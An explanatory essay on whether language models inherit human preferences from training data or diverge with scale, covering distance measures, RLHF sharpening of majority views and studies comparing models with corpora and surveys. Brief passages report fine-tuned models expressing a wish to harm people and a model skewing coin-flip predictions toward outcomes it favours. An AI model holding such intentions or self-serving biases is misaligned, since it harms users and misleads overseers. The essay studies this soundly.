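# Do language models inherit human preferences from their training data or diverge from them as they scale, and how can the difference be measured?

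## What counts as inheriting a human preference, and how distance from it is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns to do this from a vast collection of documents that people wrote, and developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. People sometimes ask these assistants questions with no correct answer, such as whether a city should ban private cars from its centre. If researchers ask a model that question a hundred times, it might answer yes 80 times and no 20 times. They call these shares a preference distribution and treat them as the model's preference on the question. The term describes only what the model outputs and leaves open whether anything lies behind it.

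People supplied most of the material that language models learn from, but whether a model has inherited human preferences depends on which people it is compared with. People who write web pages, contractors whom a company hires to judge its model's answers, and the adult population of a country disagree with one another, so a model can match one group closely and differ from the others. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares model answers with American opinion polls and treats alignment with human opinion as "an inherently subjective quantity that depends on who it is measured against".

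### Where human preferences enter a model

At the start of training, a language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published all the data and the intermediate versions. Those models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other documents, then on another 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.

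This stage produces a base model, which is not yet much use in conversation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went straight on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and fragments of web-page metadata.

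A base model picks up human preferences from what writers chose to say and from what developers chose to keep. The Olmo 3 recipe repeats documents that score well on quality, so its corpus reflects its developers' selection from the internet. The recipe also deliberately mixes instruction examples and worked reasoning into the last part of base training. A base model may therefore have seen some assistant-style text, and its answers are not a clean sample of what people write on their own.

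Everything after this point is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to questions paired with good answers. The model takes on the preferences of whoever wrote those answers. Hired people wrote them for early systems, but now another model often does. *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracked models' stances through post-training, found that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's final value profile.

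Developers next train the assistant on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the classic version, they use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation leaves out the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs.

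*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the raters for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the standard method for training on human preferences. They were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater each, to save money. Their choices were not purely their own, because the researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts.

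Models now do much of this judging. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. People often still influence a model's judgements by writing the principles it applies (Anthropic calls its list a constitution). Many developers add a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and code, where value judgements have little direct influence.

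### Three baselines and one invented question

Suppose 45% of surveyed adults would ban cars from the city centre. A ban is favoured by 65% of the training documents that take a side and 75% of the answers that raters approved. Asked whether to ban cars, the base model answers yes 63% of the time, and the post-trained assistant made from it does so 97% of the time.

The 45% is a population baseline, meaning the answers a surveyed population gave to the same question. This baseline is the easiest to obtain because polling organisations have already collected the answers. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls, with weights that correct for who tends to respond, and could break the answers down by 60 demographic groups. But there are many populations to compare a model with. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared four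 training stages of one seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, with three sets of survey answers. Post-training moved the model's answers closer to those in the World Values Survey and further from those in the other two. A researcher with only one of those surveys could have reported, in good faith, that post-training makes a model more like people or less like them, depending on the survey.

The 65% is a corpus baseline, an estimate of the mix of stances in the documents the model trained on. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, constructed such baselines for 32 questions about US Supreme Court cases. They searched open training corpora for keywords, which turned up 206 documents in one corpus for a case on lethal injection. They then had a Llama model grade each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly for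 it) and converted the average grade into a probability. The researchers also graded 80 documents by hand, and the rank correlation between their grades and the model's was 0.68, which is decent but leaves room for error.

The conversion may also give very different bodies of opinion the same percentage. If it is linear, a corpus in which every document leans mildly in favour (grade 4) comes out at 75%, and so does one in which three quarters of the documents are fully in favour and the rest fully against.

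The 75% is a rater baseline, the least reliable of the three. It comes from the judgements of the people whose comparisons were used in post-training. Raters can choose only among the answers they see, so if both answers favour the ban, their choice doesn't show whether they support it. Their choices also may not reflect settled views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters form an opinion on the spot or answer without having one. Removing the least consistent raters from the paper's data flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A model could therefore differ from a rater baseline simply because the baseline is unstable.

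With the baselines in place, the two main terms can have exact meanings. Inheritance is a close match between a model's preferences and a named human baseline, where training on data from that baseline produced the match. Divergence is a systematic gap between a model's preferences and a named human baseline that remains after one has allowed for noise and for question wording. Here are the gaps in the car question, in percentage points:

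| | Population (45%) | Corpus (65%) | Raters (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (63%) | 18 | 2 | 12 |
| Post-trained model (97%) | 52 | 32 | 22 |

The base model inherits its preference from its corpus but differs from the public by 18 points, because the documents lean 20 points further towards a ban than the public does. The post-trained model matches none of the three human baselines (the public, the corpus and the raters). Of its 52-point distance from the public, 20 points were already in the corpus, the raters exceed the corpus by another 10, and no human baseline accounts for the remaining 22. Whether the training objectives should be expected to produce this overshoot is a separate question.

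Inheritance also requires that the training data caused the model's preference, which a table of gaps between model and human answers cannot establish. A base model at 63% may have learned that preference from its corpus, or it may have landed close to the human figure for some other reason. Telling these apart would require changing the documents, retraining the model and checking whether its answers change accordingly.

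If one records only the most common answer, the corpus, the raters and both models all come out as "yes", and the post-trained model looks like a perfect copy of its raters. This happens with real models too. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while people's answers were more spread out. The model closely resembled Democratic voters when only majority answers were compared, but not when the whole distributions were.

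### Distance on a single question

Total variation distance generalises the subtraction in the table to any number of options. If p and q are the two distributions, then

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the options. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. For the base model and the public it gives ½(|0.63 − 0.45| + |0.37 − 0.55|) = 0.18, the same 18 points as before.

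Part of any measured distance is sampling error, so a gap has to be larger than that error would explain before it counts as divergence. Xu and colleagues drew 30 answers per question from each model. If the true share is 63%, the standard error for 30 independent answers is about nine points. At that sample size, a 2-point gap can't be distinguished from sampling error, and even the 18-point gap from the public is only about two standard errors.

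Disagreement among people also sets a floor for the distance between models and humans. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared the labels that models and human annotators gave to the same material. The total variation distance between models and humans was 0.49, only slightly more than the 0.45 between one half of the humans and the other. Random labels gave 0.75. With a coarser set of labels, the gap was clearer, with a distance of 0.32 between models and humans and 0.19 between the two halves of the humans.

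Total variation does not account for the order of the options, for example when a question asks how much something worries the respondent and offers four possible answers.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| A fair amount | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Not much | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Not at all | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Total variation from people | | 0.20 | 0.20 |
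| Wasserstein distance from people | | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Both models move 20 points away from "a great deal", Model A to the neighbouring answer and Model B to the far end of the scale. Total variation is the same for both, but Wasserstein distance is larger for Model B. Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share moved times the number of steps it travels. It equals the sum of the absolute differences between people's and the model's running totals, where the running total at each option is the share choosing that option or any above it on the list. For Model B the running totals differ by 0.20 after each of the first three options, so the distance is 0.60. Dividing by the number of steps on the scale, here three, puts the result between 0 and 1.

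The method assumes that the steps between answer options are equal, which survey designers cannot guarantee, and it makes no sense for options without an order. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) therefore uses Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered options and total variation for the rest.

The choice can change a verdict. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had models play survey participants on 59 four-option questions about the economy. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model had an average total variation distance of 0.274 from the human answers. Spreading the answers evenly over the four options would have scored 0.271, so by this measure the model added nothing. Its Wasserstein distance was 0.443 against 0.582 for the even spread, clearly better, because its errors tended to land next door to the right answer.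 (The post-trained version did worse than the base model on both, at 0.427 and 0.643.)

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing models with human security experts. Alignment looked high under Jensen–Shannon divergence, another common measure, but dropped sharply for most models under a chi-square score, which gives extra weight to options that few people chose. The models roughly matched the distribution of human answers but overrepresented the rare ones.

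All of these measures compare only answers. Machidon (2026) found in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* that models often reach the same moral verdict as human annotators but give different reasons for it.

### Correlation across many questions

Many studies report a correlation instead of a distance. For yes-or-no questions, this can be Pearson's r between the share of people who say yes to each question and the share of the model's answers that are yes. If each question is plotted as a point using these two shares, r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when the shares have no linear relation.

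A model's answers can correlate perfectly with people's and still differ from them. Suppose 40%, 45%, 55% and 60% of people answer yes to four questions, and a model answers yes 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the time. Every five-point difference between questions among people corresponds to a 20-point difference in the model, so r is exactly 1, yet the average gap between the model and the public is 22.5 points. The public is nearly evenly split on all four questions, but the model leans strongly one way on most of them. A model that was 18 points above the public on every question would also have an r of 1.

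In *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large.

Xu and colleagues use correlation for their corpus comparison, which is still a sensible choice because an average grade turned into a probability has no natural scale, so a distance from it would be hard to interpret. A high correlation is evidence that a model leans more towards yes where its documents do, but not that it holds the documents' views in the same proportions. Inheritance in the full sense requires both.

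### Three things called scale

"Scale" can refer to at least three quantities when researchers ask whether models diverge from people as they scale. It usually means size, the number of parameters. It can also mean capability, which researchers measure with a benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects, or the amount of training, measured in tokens or computing time.

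Parameter count, amount of training and capability do not always increase together. Ettinger and colleagues report MMLU scores of 77.1 for OLMo 2 Instruct and 86.4 for Olmo 3.1 Think, which both have 32 billion parameters. Apertus Instruct has 70 billion and scores 70.2. Qwen 3, also with 32 billion, scores 88.8, but its developers used about six times as many training tokens as Olmo 3's did. The amount of training is also ambiguous, because developers can extend post-training without changing the base model, as they did when they produced Olmo 3.1 Think with a longer run of reinforcement learning.

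Suppose one study finds that the gap between models and the public widens with parameter count, and another finds that it widens with MMLU score. Apertus should have the widest gap of these four models if the first finding holds, but the narrowest if the second does. A study that follows a single model through its training run cannot test the first finding, because the number of parameters stays fixed. Researchers cannot directly pool these results or plot them on one trend line unless someone has measured the same models in all three ways.

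## What the training objectives predict

The post-trained model in the invented car example was at 97% yes, above all three human baselines. This could be an ordinary result of how developers train models, though it might look like an opinion the model formed for itself. We can work out which preferences each training objective favours with a little algebra.

### Predicting text

During base training, each token adds −log q to the loss, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take every place in the corpus where a writer answers the question about cars. If pᵢ is the share of writers who give answer i and qᵢ is the model's probability for that answer, the average loss at those places splits into two parts:

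−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The sum −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a reader who knows the writers' shares pᵢ exactly. The loss is this entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the writers' shares and positive otherwise. Entropy depends only on the text, so the loss can fall only if the KL divergence does. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) treats the entropy of language as a lower bound on any model's loss.

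With 65% of writers in favour of the ban, and natural logarithms, the figures are:

| Model's share of yes | Loss | Part of it that is KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.046 |
| 63% | 0.648 | 0.001 |
| 65% | 0.647 | 0 |
| 97% | 1.247 | 0.600 |

If 65% of writers choose one of two options, a model that gives that option a 97% probability has almost twice the loss of one that gives it 65%, and a far higher loss than one that gives each option 50%. Prediction training therefore penalizes near-unanimous answers wherever writers disagree.

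The pretraining objective also favours a closer match to the corpus as models grow. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a scaling law in which adding parameters and data shrinks the reducible part of the loss but does not change the entropy. If the trend continued indefinitely, the model would eventually match its corpus exactly.

Pretraining pushes a model to match only its own corpus. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that when image models trained on one large photo collection were tested on another, ImageNet, their loss fell with size towards a constant. The paper interprets that constant as ImageNet's entropy plus the KL divergence between the two collections, which no increase in size would remove. In the car example, a perfect base model would keep the whole 20-point gap between the documents and the public.

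### How little of the loss concerns values

The training loss is an average over every token in the corpus, and most tokens come from text such as recipes, football reports and code. Suppose one token in 10,000 settles a question of value, and the corpus favors one of two answers 65% of the time. A model that learned to predict 65% instead of 50% on all of those tokens would lower its average loss by less than 0.000005 nats. An overconfident prediction of 97% would raise the loss by only 0.00006 nats compared with the correct 65%. Both changes are too small for a developer to notice in the average loss.

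This toy calculation somewhat understates the pressure, because a writer's stance also affects the wording of the surrounding sentences. Even so, a low overall loss is weak evidence of a match on any particular value. A loss that falls with model size also doesn't establish that the model's probabilities are improving in every respect. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) divides the loss into three components and finds that only one, which it calls error-entropy, falls as models grow.

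The loss at a single word also doesn't measure the mismatch, because it combines an unavoidable part with the model's error. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* points out that separating the two requires asking humans what might have come next. For value questions, that means constructing a human baseline.

### One corpus, many speakers

The 65% is an average over people who disagree. Suppose 60% of the documents that take a side come from cycling blogs, where 95% of writers want the ban, and 40% come from motoring forums, where 20% do, which gives the overall 65%. A model predicts each token from the text before it, which usually shows what kind of document it is. The model therefore achieves the lowest loss by answering yes 95% of the time after the opening of a cycling blog post and 20% of the time after the opening of a motoring forum post.

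A base model would answer 65% only if the prompt contained no clues about the speaker, and almost every prompt contains some. For example, a multiple-choice question resembles an exam or a survey, and a polite request for advice resembles an advice column. A base model therefore learns many preferences rather than a single one, and which ones it expresses depends on the prompt. Larger models should get better at using these clues, so their answers should vary more from prompt to prompt. The training objective does not determine whether their answer to a question asked without context moves towards the public's.

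In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) illustrate this kind of prediction with the start of a story that they gave to the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. To continue it plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. The paper calls the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas. They include real people, fictional characters and AI systems from science fiction.

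### Training on reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model to increase its average score from a reward model. Without any constraint, the language model ends up always giving a single answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two answers, one of which is preferred by 51% of raters. That answer gets a slightly higher reward, so the language model gets the highest average reward by giving it every time.

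Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀, and maximise

average reward − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the new model and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the solution in this notation. For an answer y with reward r(y),

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z,

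where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check it, call the right-hand side π\*. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into (log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*))/β. Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π\*. (Xiao and colleagues use β for the weight of the penalty itself, so their exponent is r/β.)

With two answers, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e raised to β times the reward gap. If the split starts at 60/40, a ratio of 1.5, and β times the reward gap is 2, the ratio is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. The new ratio is about 11, which is a 92/8 split. The same answer still leads and training has added no new value, but a modest majority has become nearly unanimous.

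The formula can also explain the overshoot in the car example. Standard reward models are trained on the assumption that the reward gap equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. If raters prefer the pro-ban answer 75% of the time, the gap is log 3, about 1.1. Starting from the base model's 63%, training with β = 1 gives 84%, which is above both the base model and the raters. With β at about 2.7, it gives 97%. A fairly weak penalty could therefore account for all 22 points that no human baseline explained.

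Xiao and colleagues trace the mismatch to the training objective. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by the share of raters who prefer it, then rescales. The result matches the raters' preferences only if the starting model was evenly split between the answers. They stress that the mismatch occurs even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly, so better data on human preferences would not correct it.

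The effect depends heavily on how divided the raters are. The next table always starts from 60% yes. Xiao and colleagues tried penalty weights from 1 down to 0.1, which correspond to β from 1 to 10.

| Raters who prefer yes | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 51% | 61% | 62% | 69% |
| 75% | 82% | 93% | over 99.9% |

The model's answers stay divided when raters are almost evenly split, but if raters clearly lean one way, the model almost never gives the minority view, even if the starting model favoured it.

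The penalty does little to prevent this because its KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in pre-training. Completely dropping the answer that the starting model gives 40% of the time produces a divergence of only log(1/0.6), about 0.51. In the pre-training direction, the same change would make the divergence infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) reports both directions during reinforcement learning. Under an ordinary penalty, models could collapse onto a few of the starting model's ways of answering with little increase in the penalized divergence, while the divergence in the pre-training direction rose much higher.

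Training may change a model even more than the formula predicts, because the formula describes an optimum that the network might be unable to represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network can't represent that optimum, a weak penalty pushes the model towards a handful of outputs, whereas an ideal solution would keep the starting model's ranking of all acceptable outputs.

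Xiao and colleagues remove the bias in principle by replacing the KL penalty with a term that favours varied answers, so that the optimum equals the raters' shares. In practice, the unmodified method made a small model, OPT-1.3B, produce unnatural text, so they applied the new term only to answers to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability. The restricted version reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

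Reward training can make an answer common even if the base model almost never gives it. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, but language models give some tiny probability to almost any text, and reward training can raise it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. If β times the reward gap is 14, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance becomes more likely than not. Christian and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, one can describe any model as a reward-trained version of any other, given a suitable reward. How far post-training departs from the corpus is therefore an empirical question.

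The formula doesn't include model size, so larger models should show more of this sharpening only if something else changes with size, such as the strength of the penalty, the reward gaps or how strongly the starting model already favors one answer over another.

### Values that come with the language

The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* gives the most optimistic reading of pre-training. Human text is full of promises, accusations, excuses and justifications, and predicting it well requires learning how they work, for example that a promise binds the speaker, or that an excuse admits that a standard applies but asks for an exception. On this view, a model absorbs a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as reasonable, and post-training selects within it.

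On this view, alignment should improve as models get larger, and some of the improvement should come without extra post-training. The Cosmos Institute also names two findings that would count against the view. The first is that base models are no more inclined to behave like humans under one prompt than another. The view should pass this test easily, since any competent text predictor reacts to its prompt. The second finding, which would be a more demanding test, is that a system trained without any human-made content is as easy to align as a language model.

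As evidence, the essay cites a comparison of base and post-trained models on thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with many rounds, where reciprocity and retaliation matter, base models predicted people's decisions better by nearly ten to one, while post-trained models did better in one-shot games. This supports the idea that pre-training captures a broad range of human behaviour, and the essay counts bad behaviour such as bluffing and corner-cutting as part of what models inherit. The claim that models inherit human behaviour is therefore hard to test without a named baseline, because almost anything a model does resembles something that some people do.

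### Knowing a value and holding it

A model that can imitate both good and bad people is not necessarily good. The Cosmos Institute raises this objection itself, and it has a longer history in AI safety. Here, a model knows a human value if it can predict what people would judge to be good, and it holds that value if its own choices follow that judgement.

Training a model to predict text rewards it for knowing what people value. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 could already tell users which outcomes are good about as well as an average person, and that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected this to be harder. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those outcomes. According to the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI reply that the difficulty was always getting an AI to care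 about human values, not getting it to understand them. In an analogy from an older MIRI document that Barnett quotes, people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't start to disapprove of contraception.

The training objectives give some reason to expect a gap between predicting human preferences and acting on them. Mispredicting people's moral judgements raises the prediction loss, but acting against those judgements raises a training loss only if developers include cases that penalise it. Post-training includes a great many such cases, but researchers still dispute how models behave in situations that nobody thought to include. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, allows that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, starts instead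 from the worry that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed and that the program may fit human intentions poorly.

People who expect language models to inherit human preferences and people who expect them to diverge agree that larger models will represent human values more accurately. They disagree about whether the models' choices will reflect those values, and better predictions of human judgements cannot settle that.

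The survey experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues shows a milder version of the same gap. When asked directly to estimate how Americans had answered, the post-trained 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was off by 0.185 in total variation distance, compared with 0.427 when it played participants. The 7-billion-parameter version was off by 0.285 and 0.372, so the larger model was better at estimating public opinion but worse at reproducing it. Playing a participant isn't the same as stating one's own view, and two models are weak evidence of a trend. Still, a model's estimates of people's answers evidently can become more accurate while the answers it produces become less like theirs.

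### One character chosen from many

Marks and colleagues propose that pre-training teaches a model many personas and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the source of the assistant's own answers. In the strictest version of this account, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, with each training answer raising the weight of the personas that would have given it. They consider this version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

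In the car example, this predicts a shift that the reward formula for a single question would miss. Suppose that none of the post-training data mentions cars, but that its careful, friendly answers are nine times as likely to come from the cycling bloggers as from the motorists. The bloggers' weight rises from 60% to 93%, and the share of yes answers rises from 65% to 90% because the bloggers' opinion happens to go with their way of writing. In this example the share could never pass 95%, the bloggers' own figure, whereas direct reward for saying yes has no such ceiling.

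The evidence for such side effects is fairly good. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code when users hadn't asked for it later expressed a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts requested insecure code, presumably because writing it then implied nothing bad about the character. They also cite a study in which researchers added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text, and the finished assistants' behaviour shifted accordingly. This comes closer to demonstrating inheritance than any correlation does, because the researchers changed the text themselves and then observed the effect on behaviour.

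One of their own tests fits less neatly with the idea that the preference belongs only to the Assistant, because such a preference shouldn't affect how the model predicts a user's coin flip. A user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin came up heads and one it disliked if tails, and the model had to continue the message with the result. It wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across variants of the test, the base model usually stayed near 50%.

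If the persona account is right, an assistant can differ from the general public and still resemble a recognisable kind of person, so researchers should compare it with subgroups of the public as well as with the public average. Marks and colleagues make few firm predictions about larger models. They expect that much more post-training could teach behaviour that does not come from any persona, which would weaken the account, but they had not noticed this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Later models are also trained on text about earlier chatbots, so the assistant behaviour they learn may come partly from other models.

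### Values beyond the data

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, expect the most independence from training. They conclude from models' choices between pairs of outcomes that value systems emerge which "neither purely mirror training data nor follow simple rewards". They predict that as models become more capable, their preferences will become more coherent and more similar across models.

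Neither trend would by itself be a departure from human preferences. Sharpening alone can make a model's preferences more coherent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each 60% of the time, asking about each pair once will produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, 24% of the time. If each preference rises to 92%, cycles fall to about 7%, while the ranking stays the same.

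Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pre-training data causes the growing resemblance between models. The loss decomposition predicts this, since models that fit the same text more closely also become more like one another. The values of large models would go beyond the data only if they converged on something other than the stances in their corpora, and testing that requires measuring those stances.

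## Political opinions in training text, in models and in surveys

Few developers publish their training data, so few researchers have compared a model's opinions with those in the text it learned from. Xu and colleagues did so for American constitutional disputes, and Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did so for policy issues in European elections. Both found that models lean towards the positions their training text favours. This is consistent with inheritance but also with other explanations, largely because big collections of web text all lean in much the same direction.

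### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

The human answers in Xu and colleagues' study come from surveys that asked Americans about 32 Supreme Court decisions, with between 1,500 and 2,158 respondents per case. Each question explains a dispute and offers two opposing positions, one of which is the Court's. For example, 53.6% of respondents agreed with the Court that states cannot prohibit in-person religious gatherings because of Covid-19. Agreement was 77.4% among Republicans and 29% among Democrats. The researchers used the public, Democrats, Republicans and the justices' own votes as four separate baselines.

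The researchers searched for training documents using keywords for the topic and the names of the plaintiff and defendant. American writers usually cite a case by those names, so including them removes a lot of irrelevant text. Including them probably also favours legal and news writing over text such as a forum argument about abortion that never mentions a lawsuit. The researchers kept only documents under 4,000 words, because the model that graded them could not process longer ones. In Dolma, the corpus behind an earlier generation of OLMo models, this left between 57 and 2,005 documents per case.

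Llama-3-70B then graded how far each document supported the ruling. Its grades matched one person's almost as closely as a second person's did. The two people independently graded the same 20 documents, and their grades had a rank correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.70 between Llama's grades and one of theirs. Leaving out a random fifth of the documents, repeated 100 times, barely changed the average grades, so the averages don't depend on a few odd documents. That check would not reveal a systematic error in the keywords or the grading, since every subsample would contain it.

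Eight post-trained models answered the survey questions, in three wordings and with the options in both orders. Only two of them, both seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, had trained on Dolma, the corpus that the researchers searched. Across the 32 cases, the correlation between the model's answers and Dolma's grades was 0.57 for OLMo-SFT, which had only supervised fine-tuning, and 0.63 for OLMo-Instruct, which had also trained on comparisons of answers. The grades therefore account for 32% and 40% of the variation in answers (the squares of the correlations). Some of the rest must be noise, because each model gave only 30 answers per case and the grades are imperfect, but other influences could explain much of it.

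Only two models' answers correlated significantly with those of any surveyed group. Llama-3-70B correlated with Democrats, and T0, an older model, correlated with the public as a whole.

The corpora explain much of this. Xu and colleagues compared five of them directly with the survey and found that their leanings were similar to one another but different from the respondents'. A model that reproduced Dolma's leanings perfectly would therefore differ from the American public. This gap is not very surprising, since a survey collects answers even from people who have never thought about a case, while those who write about it are probably mostly journalists, lawyers and campaigners.

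### Comparing two correlations

A model's correlation with its corpus can be significant while its correlation with the public is not, even if the two correlations barely differ, so this pattern doesn't show that the model follows the corpus more closely. Any comparison of the two correlations also has to account for their shared data. Both use the same model's answers to the same 32 questions, so a few odd answers would affect both.

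Xu and colleagues therefore use the Williams test, which takes into account how strongly the two baselines correlate with each other. Let 1 stand for the model, 2 for the corpus and 3 for a group of respondents, so that r₁₂ is the correlation between the model and the corpus. With n questions, the test statistic is

t = (r₁₂ − r₁₃) √[(n − 1)(1 + r₂₃)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁₂ + r₁₃)²(1 − r₂₃)³],

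where K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃. (The paper prints r₁₂ instead of r₂₃ under the first root, apparently by mistake.) With 32 questions, t has to be beyond about 2.05 in either direction for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

Llama-3-70B's correlation was 0.53 with RedPajama, an open corpus that approximates its training data, and 0.48 with Democrats. This difference could easily be due to chance. If RedPajama and Democrats correlate with each other at 0.3, the test statistic t is about 0.28, and even if they correlated at 0.9 it would be only 0.71. With so few questions, the test can detect only large differences. If RedPajama and Democrats correlate at 0.3, the model's correlation with Democrats would have to fall to about 0.14 before the test could distinguish it from 0.53.

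The public is the only baseline with which T0 correlates significantly. This does not show that T0 is closer to the public than to the corpora, because its correlation with the public is not significantly higher than its correlation with any corpus.

Both versions of OLMo are still significantly closer to Dolma than to the human groups under this test. So is GPT-4o, which makes the result harder to interpret as inheritance, because OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4o trained on. Gemma, whose training data Google has not published either, also correlates significantly with Dolma. These models probably learned from similar web pages, but a model evidently does not need to have trained on Dolma itself to give answers that match the opinions in it.

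### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues took random samples of documents instead of searching by keyword, which let them estimate how much political text a corpus contains as well as which way it leans. They had a language model sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, a category that also takes in everything non-political. The first version of their paper covered the four collections of text used to train OLMo 2:

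| OLMo 2 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training corpus | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Final part of base training | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Preference comparisons | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

Political text is a small part of each collection, and most of it leans left. A 2026 revision added OLMo 3 and two models from other developers, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The corpora of all three also lean left.

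To check their results without relying on a model's reading of the documents, Ceron and colleagues looked up which news outlets the documents came from. In RefinedWeb, Falcon 2's corpus, 85.9% of the documents from outlets with a known leaning came from left-leaning ones. But the list of outlets is itself mostly left-leaning, and the share was 62% when an earlier version of the paper corrected for that. The direction of the lean is therefore well supported, but its size depends on methodological choices like this correction.

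The researchers then labelled the political documents as supporting or opposing each of eight policies. A corpus's stance on a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. In OLMo 2's main corpus, 1,513 sampled documents support stronger environmental protection and 376 oppose it, which gives a stance of 0.60.

To measure the models' opinions, they used 239 statements from voting advice applications (websites that match voters with parties) in seven European countries. One statement is that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model responded to six versions of every statement, including a negated one, 30 times under each of 12 instructions. That makes 2,160 answers per statement from each model, compared with Xu and colleagues' 30 per case.

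They combined the statements on each policy into one score, giving more weight to those on which the model was more consistent. A model that scores 0.9 on one pro-welfare statement and −0.1 on another gets 0.80 for welfare, whereas a plain average would give 0.40. The corpus scores are not weighted this way, so the two sets of scores can be compared in pattern but not in strength.

In the revised paper, the average correlation between models and their training data is 0.88. For the successive stages of OLMo 3, it ranges from 0.91 to 0.96. Pythia's correlation with its training corpus, the Pile, is not significant, though it was 0.63 in an earlier version of the paper.

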